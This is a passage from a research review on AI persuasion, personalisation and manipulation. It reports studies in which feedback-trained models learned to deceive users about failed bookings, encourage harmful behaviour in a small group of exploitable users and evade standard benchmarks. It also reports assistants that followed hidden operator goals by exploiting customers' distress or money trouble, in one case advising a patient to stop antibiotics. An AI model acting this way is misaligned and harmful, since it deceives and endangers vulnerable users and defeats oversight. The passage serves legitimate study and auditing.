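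However, the models without personal information could still adapt to the participant. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and someone who opposes a policy because of its cost will probably say so, which lets the model answer that objection without a profile. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about the person in advance, and the total benefit of adapting to them could be larger. Some of the advantage of conversations over fixed messages may come from this adaptation, though a conversation also lets the model present more facts.

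Earlier experiments show that the effect of a strong generic approach can easily be mistaken for an effect of personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues ran three political experiments in which every chatbot tailored its answers to the participant's stated preferences. An analysis done afterwards identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment that included a group without personalisation found no significant difference between the groups.

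The volume of facts also helps explain why AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that models were 4.6 percentage points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and the models' 294. In a second experiment, the same debaters were coached on how the AI argued, but the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its advantage fell to zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). If the models had been much better than the debaters at adapting to each person, they should have kept some of their advantage under these limits.

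### Backgrounds and remembered conversations

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can store a user's occupation and tailor explanations to it. Yazan and colleagues tested this kind of tailoring with 407 people in Britain, using a fictional city that faced flooding. Participants read that experts recommended a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. They decided whether to approve it and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

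Every version of the assistant used the same counterarguments. One explained them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Another added greetings, praise and emojis to seem warm, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made it about 7 points less effective, and so did warmth alone. Combining the two made it 3.6 points less effective, which was not a significant difference. The separate effects of tailoring and warmth were smaller than the study could reliably detect, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but there was no evidence that tailoring helped.

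The tailoring was also rather clumsy. The assistant told participants that it was fitting its explanations to their background, which may have made the attempt to persuade more obvious. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, but the analogies they included added no information about the budget. A system that chose different arguments for different people without saying so could have had a different effect.

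Tailoring made no detectable difference to decisions. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used.

The effects of tailoring might take longer than one conversation to appear. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues followed 992 people through five daily conversations in which a chatbot gave them advice about relationships. One chatbot received summaries of the user's earlier conversations, another received a profile written from a long questionnaire, and a third had no stored information about the user.

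Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept impossible suggestions more often in a test after the last conversation. After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups said they were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalisation did. The memory group's chatbot had no memories to use at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. Willingness rose in every group over the five days, but faster in the questionnaire group than in the group without personalisation.

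People whose chatbot had memory accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often in the final test, and the amount of personal information they disclosed grew faster from day to day. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the many outcomes tested. The chatbots were not trying to change anyone's mind, so the study measured receptiveness to advice, not persuasion. But greater disclosure could still matter for influence, because it gives a susceptibility model more data to learn from.

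### Attitudes and behaviour

Most of these trials measured stated beliefs, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, also measured behaviour. Two experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain tested whether conversations with language models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

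The researchers then checked whether the approaches that most increased support for a petition also produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was significant, but with so few data points, a moderate relationship is still possible. For the first correlation, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55.

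Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the approaches and 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act. Conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on attitudes (r = 0.87 in the first experiment) but not on signing (r = −0.15).

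Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. These results don't rule out that changing a person's opinion affects what that person does, because the correlations compare approaches rather than individuals.

These results are a problem for a susceptibility model trained on stated attitudes. Suppose the clinic that sends reminders about health checks trained its assistant on patients' ratings of how worthwhile a check seems. The assistant would learn to focus on giving evidence to sceptical patients. Their ratings might rise without many more bookings, while patients who already approved of health checks and only needed help choosing a date would get little attention. The model could predict changes in ratings accurately and still choose patients and messages that do little to increase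 bookings.

In the study of nearly 77,000 people, the reward model was trained on attitude ratings, and the estimated effect of tailoring, 0.43 points, was on attitudes. Tailoring might have a larger or smaller effect on behaviour.

Wei and colleagues' hidden-sensing experiment measured opinions and ratings. They also describe experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

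### Why the results conflict

Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Its greatest possible benefit is

(average effect when everyone gets their own best message) − (average effect of the best single message)

Suppose message A moves half of a population by 10 points and the other half by 8, and message B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves them by 9 points on average. Perfect tailoring moves them by 10, so it adds only 1 point. If the system relies on a trait that identifies the better message for 60% of people, the average is

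0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2

and the gain shrinks to 0.2 points. If A is the better message for everyone, tailoring adds nothing.

Both problems probably affect these studies. Demographics and personality don't predict well which argument will work on someone, and Shen and colleagues also found that profiles barely improved predictions of belief change. A strong generic message leaves little for tailoring to add. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, models prompted to provide information significantly outperformed human persuaders in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups examined. This suggests that the same fact-heavy approach works on many kinds of people.

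Small samples may make the results look more contradictory than they are. The confidence interval from the study of nearly 77,000 people implies a standard error of about 0.11 points. If precision grows with the square root of the sample size, a similar study with 300 people, the number who debated GPT-4, would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. By the standard used earlier for sample sizes, it could reliably detect only a gain of about 5 points, more than ten times the gain in the larger study. A small study may miss a real gain as small as the larger study's, or exaggerate it.

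The studies also used different settings and measured different outcomes, so a result from one may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues note that the experiments by Matz and colleagues covered consumer marketing, political appeals and health messages, and that the outcomes included how persuasive people rated a message and their willingness to pay or donate. Choosing between products may depend more on personal taste than judging a policy does. Participants in the debate experiment were assigned a side to argue, which might not have been their own, and most conditions tended to move them further towards that side.

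### Measured susceptibility and vulnerable people

In almost all of these studies, a writer or a model received facts about a person and had to work out how to use them. GPT-4 might be told that its opponent was a 40-year-old graduate, but it had no records of which arguments had worked on such people. A susceptibility model would estimate which arguments are likely to work on them.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured people's responses to various political ads, then used machine learning to predict which ad would work best on whom. In new survey experiments, they compared this approach with two others, one of which showed everyone the ad that had tested best overall. When all the ads were about the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives.

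This relative gain is much larger than the one-twentieth that personal information added to conversations with language models. However, the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and choosing ads by more than one characteristic did not improve the results. The advantage was also smaller when the system chose which policy to raise with each person. Targeting based on measured responses evidently works well in some cases, and it may not need a detailed profile.

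The reward model used by Hackenburg and colleagues also learned from measured responses, and personal information improved it by less than 1 point. But it could only choose between replies that one model had written under the same instructions, so it could not give facts to one person and a story to another, even if their past responses suggested that it should. In the email trial, the system could switch strategies for each user, but it had very few responses to learn from.

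A small average gain can also hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring made messages 20 points more effective for 2% of users and did nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Those users could be people in distress or in debt. A study the size of theirs would include about 1,500 such people, easily enough to detect a 20-point effect, but only if the researchers could identify them. The personal details that the models received covered demographics, politics and trust in AI, but not distress or money trouble.

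## How assistants come to exploit vulnerable users, and whether it can be detected

An assistant can single out vulnerable users even if nobody builds a susceptibility model for it. If a company trains it on users' approval, it can learn which users approve of bad advice. The business that deploys the assistant can also give it a hidden sales goal, and the assistant may then use whatever a customer discloses to meet it. In either case, there is no resulting profile that a user or a regulator could ask to see.

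### Training on user approval

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training a model on these ratings, which cost the company nothing, should produce replies that users like, but people sometimes like replies that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings.

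The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and generated about 128,000 openings for four kinds of conversation. A copy of the model played the users and rated the replies, except in conversations about trying something risky, where GPT-4o-mini rated them.

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
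|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the harmful consequences |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

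Training ran in rounds. In each round, the current model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers marked the best-rated conversations with a thumbs up and the worst-rated with a thumbs down. They then adjusted the model to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, and used the new version in the next round. The original model gave almost no harmful replies, except in some of the conversations about risky behaviour, and it could find better-rated replies only through random variation in what it wrote. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

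### How the model learns whom to target

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would rate a difficult truth more highly. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only some users were exploitable. These users' background information included a trait suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and did not reward harmful replies.

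Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others. The result was the same when the backgrounds did not describe the exploitable users as gullible, so the model could evidently tell the two groups apart in other ways.

A simplified calculation shows why training leads assistants to exploit vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of honest advice. A model that is always honest gets approval from 98% of users, and one that always encourages gets it from 2%. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it prefers gets approval from 100%. Training therefore favours using any cue that separates the groups, however few exploitable users there are. A company that tracked only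 the average rating would see an improvement of two percentage points over the always-honest model.

The result is a susceptibility model that exists as a pattern inside the trained assistant. Studies of personal disclosures in ChatGPT histories suggest that real conversations contain plenty of cues the assistant could use.

### Countermeasures that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing existing safety data into the training. This made little difference in therapy-style conversations, even when safety data was as much as 75% of the total.

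GPT-4o-mini also reviewed the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The experiments tested four versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed the filter. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users might never suspect such a remark, whereas they would probably discover a false confirmation at the airport.

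Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not change at all. This makes sense because a model that misbehaves only when it detects certain cues will look harmless in a test that leaves them out. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harm in therapy-style conversations remained.

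Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied to a user. The reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, although training had not included any written reasoning. Sometimes it openly described manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. They caution that such text may not reflect the process that produces the reply, so a developer could not rely on it to find the problem.

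### What real ratings contain

The users in these experiments were all simulated. The researchers chose which of them would approve of harm, and it is unclear whether 2% of real users would do the same, or whether those who did would be as easy to identify. The conversations were only one or two turns long, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm further. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, gave similar results, but these are still small by current standards.

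The training loop is realistic. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and that a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI drew attention to sycophancy as a risk of this kind of training. It remains unclear whether real ratings reward harmful agreement.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three datasets in which people had compared replies. They used a language model to grade how strongly each reply agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

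| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The gaps were modest and often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when a user had made a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

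But when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like the ratings that a company collects from its own users, and someone might ask for approval of a bad decision on these subjects. Across the datasets, the preference for agreement was also stronger when users seemed unreceptive to disagreement. These results suggest that real ratings contain some of the signal that the simulation assumed, although they do not show that vulnerable people cast those votes, since the study classified messages rather than people.

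Developers can also have a language model do the rating, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on ratings from an AI judge instructed to emphasise or play down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to raise it, and values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

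### Memory, profiles and sycophancy

Cheng (2026) reports that when users asked for personal advice, AI models endorsed their actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Several studies have tested whether models agree even more when they have information about the user.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and counted a reply as agreement if it found no fault with the person asking. Adding a profile condensed from a student's conversations raised agreement by 45% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% with GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect with GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though the full conversations raised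 agreement by 25% with Llama 4 Scout.

These students had not written the dilemmas, and an unhelpful reply to a forum question is hard to tell from a kind one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed the second problem by counting only agreement with claims that needed correcting. They wrote 3,298 messages to suit invented users and tested 14 models. Placing the matching invented user's profile just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

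A model may agree more when it has a user's profile without targeting that user. Jain and colleagues found that even synthetic conversations unrelated to the user made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a conversation with a different invented user also increased inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured what share of profiles triggered sycophancy on the same question. At least three-quarters of profiles did so in 57.8% of cases, and a quarter or fewer did so in only 5.5%.

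Personal information therefore seems to make models agree more with almost everyone. Politics may be an exception, because Jain and colleagues found that explanations of political topics reflected a student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views correctly.

An assistant that agrees equally with everyone can still harm vulnerable users the most. Praising a user's holiday plan does little harm, but a user in a mental health crisis may act on a dangerous belief if the assistant agrees with it. Jain and colleagues mention that ChatGPT wrote to a psychiatric patient that he could fly from a 19-storey building if he believed hard enough. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* lists some of the researchers' proposed remedies, such as having models flag replies that agree too much and letting users adjust personalisation during long conversations.

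### Hidden operator goals

An assistant on a company's website follows standing instructions that customers cannot see. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested the effect of adding a sales goal to those instructions. In one example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's money trouble as the reason.

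The researchers built 540 everyday decisions of this kind, each with two options, and tested 15 models. They first asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend when the operator had set no goal, and kept only the decisions on which it clearly favoured one. They then made the other option the operator's goal. If the model now recommended that option more often, the operator's instruction was the likely reason, since the model had favoured the alternative without it.

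Each customer message disclosed one of four vulnerabilities and was paired with a matched message that disclosed the opposite. Two language models judged whether each reply pushed the operator's option, and whether it exploited the disclosure by using it as a reason or as pressure. Sympathy alone did not count as exploitation. The full dataset contains 619,600 replies.

The matched messages are necessary because an assistant can exploit almost any disclosure. It can tell a customer with plenty of money that they can easily afford the expensive option. To measure the extra exploitation of vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences:

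(V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here V is the percentage of replies to vulnerable customers that exploit the disclosure, and C is the percentage for the matched customers. The subscript 1 means that the assistant has a goal, and 0 means that it has none. Suppose, with invented figures, that a goal raises exploitation from 4% to 24% for customers who are short of money, and from 3% to 13% for customers who are not:

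(24 − 4) − (13 − 3) = 10 percentage points

The goal made the assistant exploit both kinds of customer more often, but the increase was 10 points larger for customers short of money. The table gives the results when the operator simply told the assistant to get the customer to choose an option.

| Customer's disclosure | Matched disclosure | Effect in nine open models | Effect in six closed models |
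|---|---|---|---|
| Too anxious to think straight | Calm, with time to decide | +6.7 points | +8.7 points |
| Very short of money | Money is not an issue | +10.4 points | +9.0 points |
| Does not understand such things | Knows them in some detail | −3.4 points | −6.8 points |
| Has nobody to talk to about it | Has family and friends to ask | 0.0 points | −0.6 points |

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 exploited users' distress or money trouble to do so. The open models pushed the option that served this goal in 13.9% of replies without an instruction to do so and 54.1% with one. The three Gemini models followed the instruction in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies.

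The negative figures for lack of knowledge mean that the goal increased exploitation more for customers who said they were well informed. Praising someone's expertise may be an easy way to sell them something. Vulnerability in the ordinary sense does not always predict which customers a model will pressure more.

The effects grew when the instructions promised the assistant 100 points for success and told it to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears". In the open models, the effect rose to 11.6 points for distress and 15.8 for money trouble. Telling the model to consider the customer's beliefs, wants and fears in effect tells it to estimate their susceptibility. Earlier systems needed questionnaires or months of records to do this, but here the operator only had to add a single sentence to the instructions.

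The models also exploited different vulnerabilities depending on the operator's goal. When the operator wanted to sell a more expensive or faster option, distress increased exploitation by 14.5 points and money trouble by 5.7. When the operator wanted the customer to skip a protective step, such as a second opinion, distress increased it by 1.7 points and money trouble by 12.7. Replies to anxious customers mostly promised relief, while replies to customers short of money mostly presented the option as a saving or an investment. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite advised a waiter who could not afford to miss work to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on the fourth day, calling the remaining pills "mostly just an expensive precaution".

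### The models that resisted

Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% when simply told to, but it used customers' money trouble against them 6.7 points less often than it used the matched disclosure. When told to sell a $120 seat selection to a customer who was short of money, it advised against buying.

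The older GPT-4.1-mini exploited vulnerabilities much as the open models did, so developers can apparently change this behaviour. But newer models are not automatically better. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for money trouble.

The study used invented customers and companies, and each conversation had one message and one reply. The goal always conflicted with the model's own recommendation, so the study does not show how often real operators give assistants such goals. Exploitation was also harder to judge than whether a reply pushed an option. The two judging models' agreement was 0.60 on exploitation and 0.85 on pushing, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the two judges agreed, their labels nearly always matched those of human annotators.

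### What hidden goals do to people's choices

Jiang and colleagues measured only what assistants write, without customers acting on it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI adviser's hidden goals affected 233 people. Participants considered hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to the adviser. One version of the adviser tried to benefit the user, a second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

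| Decision | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but its effect sizes fit the figures in the table. The tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched, so an operator could cause harm without knowing any psychology. At least three-quarters of participants still described the manipulative advisers as helpful. Jiang and colleagues report that the same group, in a later paper with GPT-4o advisers, found that a hidden goal raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold.

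Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people more susceptible. In financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option. People who were unemployed or trusted AI more also appeared more susceptible, but neither association was statistically significant. For ethical reasons, the researchers had excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make the experiment distressing. The results are therefore little evidence about the people that the simulated therapist and the sales assistants exploited.

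In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how a hidden goal in an AI system affects a choice with a real reward. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book, which the readers believed they would receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards they said whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share of the named books that were actually sponsored, counting participants who noticed nothing as zero.

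| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

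People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade them nearly tripled it. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce this share.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by showing less enthusiasm for the others, which they described more briefly and with more caveats. They also connected sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when any of these three differences was larger. However, the researchers did not vary the tactics at random, so this may be partly because some readers both prompted more personal replies and were easier to persuade.

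The experiment shows that an assistant can redirect choices, but not that it harmed anyone. Sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, because the researchers selected them at random. About a third of people in every group kept their book when offered a dollar instead, and the groups did not differ significantly. After people learned about the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. If an operator promoted a bad loan instead, customers might be more careful, or the operator might gain much more from each careless customer.

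### Whether manipulative wording works

The adviser experiment raised the possibility that a hidden goal matters more than the tactics used to pursue it. Google DeepMind researchers tested this on a larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, it was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

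In the conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions asked for them and 8.8% when they did not. Both versions changed the beliefs of more participants than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. How often the model used manipulative tactics was therefore a poor guide to how well it influenced people.

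Results on the other subjects were more mixed. When the assistant was asked to manipulate people, more of them strengthened their existing beliefs about investments and more reversed their preferences about supplements, but there was no significant difference in several other outcomes. Effects also varied between countries, especially between India and the other two.

Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those that disparaged a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a model may turn to fear or guilt when someone is already resisting. In PUPPET, the dataset of conversations with a hidden aim, manipulative wording also showed little sign of predicting belief change.

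This limits what anyone can learn by reading transcripts, because a calm reply may sway a user where one full of obvious pressure fails. Whether a failed attempt at manipulation is still wrong is a separate, moral question.

### Detecting exploitation from a conversation

Developers can test a model with and without a goal, but an outside auditor may have only a conversation that a customer has shared. For this situation, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on replies from the open models under an undisguised goal, then tested the classifiers on new decisions, other kinds of instructions and unseen models.

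One task was to separate replies that exploited a disclosure from ordinary sales talk. The test data was split evenly between the two, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best classifier was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it could also read the customer's message. General-purpose language models not trained for the task reached at most 62%. The trained classifiers worked about as well on closed models as on open ones, so an auditor could build one without help from the company that made the assistant.

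Accuracy on balanced data overstates how useful a classifier would be in practice, because most replies are harmless. Jiang and colleagues also tested a classifier on a more natural mixture, in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative. Based on their figures, it would find 61 of the 91 exploitative replies in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 32 others. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and the error rates stayed the same, about five out of six flagged replies would be harmless. A person would have to check the flagged replies before anyone accused a company.

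The classifiers also missed exploitation more often when the customer was vulnerable. The classifier that used both the message and the reply missed 28.6% of exploitative replies from open models when customers were short of money, compared with 10.4% when they were not. Sympathetic replies also mention the customer's difficulties, so their wording can be very similar to that of exploitative ones.

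The classifiers had more trouble with new vulnerabilities than with new models. Jiang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen exploitative reply higher than a randomly chosen other reply. Guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on three of the vulnerabilities and tested on the fourth scored 73%, compared with 84% for one trained on the same number of replies covering all four. Leaving a family of models out of the training data lowered the score by only 1.4 points. Real customers have many more than four kinds of vulnerability, and assistants might exploit bereavement or addiction, for example, with arguments that were not in the classifiers' training data.

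Establishing who is responsible is harder still. Models sometimes push an option without any instruction, so an exploitative reply does not prove that the operator asked for it. When the operator's goal was undisguised, classifiers could distinguish pushes caused by that goal from spontaneous ones with an AUROC of 94.9% on open models. When the assistant was instructed to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, the AUROC fell to 61.2% on open models and 53.3% on closed ones, which is close to guessing. Two people who tried the same task on 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

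Hiding the goal reduced how often the open models pushed it, from 54.1% of replies to 26.2%. Their extra exploitation of distress disappeared, but their extra exploitation of money trouble stayed at 10.2 points. The classifiers could still recognise exploitation in these replies. An auditor might therefore be able to show that an assistant had used a customer's money trouble against them, but not that the operator was behind it.

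Adding replies with hidden goals to the training data raised the AUROC for attribution on closed models from 53.3% to 84.3%. An auditor doesn't need to anticipate exactly how an operator will hide its goal, but doing so helps. On open models, classifiers whose training data included other ways of hiding the goal scored 81.7% on replies written like a neutral adviser, 13.6 points lower than classifiers trained on such replies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead require operators to register their commercial goals, so that auditors could look them up.

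An auditor who can talk to the assistant can also send it pairs of messages that differ only in whether the customer mentions being short of money. This could show that the assistant exploits customers who are short of money more than others. But without access to the same model under neutral instructions, the auditor would know only V₁ and C₁, and could not tell how much of the difference between them came from the operator's goal.

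## The difference between informing and manipulating

To find exploitative replies, Jiang and colleagues had judges check whether each reply used a customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure. This test works for sales talk but not for the operation example, because an assistant that writes "90% survive" puts no pressure on the patient and says nothing false. Whether it has informed or manipulated the patient depends on what makes influence manipulative, and philosophers disagree about that.

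In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), Robert Noggle separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. A theory of manipulation has to include guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making people doubt their own judgement, and exclude rational argument and coercion. Most philosophers do not make wrongness part of the definition. A common view is that manipulation is wrong by default but that a strong enough reason can outweigh the wrong, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation is not even typically bad, because people constantly use it to smooth over awkward moments.

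### Bypassing reason

Rational persuasion works through a person's reasoning, and manipulation can too. A strict definition of manipulation as bypassing reasoning covers only influence that changes behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves out nearly every ordinary case, since the targets of guilt trips and nagging do deliberate. A patient who reads that 90% survive also deliberates about the figure, and the wording affects how much it counts.

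On a looser definition, manipulation is any non-rational influence on a person's deliberation. This covers framing effects, but also many things that few people would call manipulation. Graphic warnings about smoking can influence smokers who learn nothing new from them, and people dress up for job interviews to make an impression that has little to do with how they will work. One could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but deciding which ones is close to the original problem.

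Other philosophers say that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse without bypassing it. According to Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose surgery is the patient's best option, but the patient agrees only because "survive" sounds better than "die". If the assistant's designers intended this, Renzo's account implies that they manipulated the patient, even though the patient made the right choice. It remains unclear whether the reasons that matter are the ones the patient recognises or the ones the patient actually has.

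### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their decision. Manipulation need not involve false statements, since a manipulator can frame true information to favour one interpretation or mention what other people chose.

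Susser and colleagues object to manipulation mainly because it leads people to act for reasons that are not their own, or towards ends they did not choose. They contrast two advertisements. One shows a doctor's contact details to visitors to a health website, which is unlikely to be manipulative. The other advertises a psychiatrist only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. The second advertiser relies on a model of a temporary susceptibility, and Susser and colleagues would condemn the advertisement even if every word were true.

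Open manipulation is a problem for this account. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and people on the receiving end of a guilt trip usually know what the other person wants. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at covert influence, because someone who notices an influence can take it into account. This may be true of some guilt trips, but nagging does not depend on concealment, since the parent knows what is happening and buys the phone to make it stop.

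One could instead say that the parent was coerced. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But coercion usually means leaving a person only one acceptable option, and a parent can refuse to buy a phone. An assistant that raised the operation every morning until the patient agreed would be similar. If manipulation has to be hidden, critics of this assistant need another name for what it does wrong.

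*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If so, researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy, because this would not follow from the definition of manipulation.

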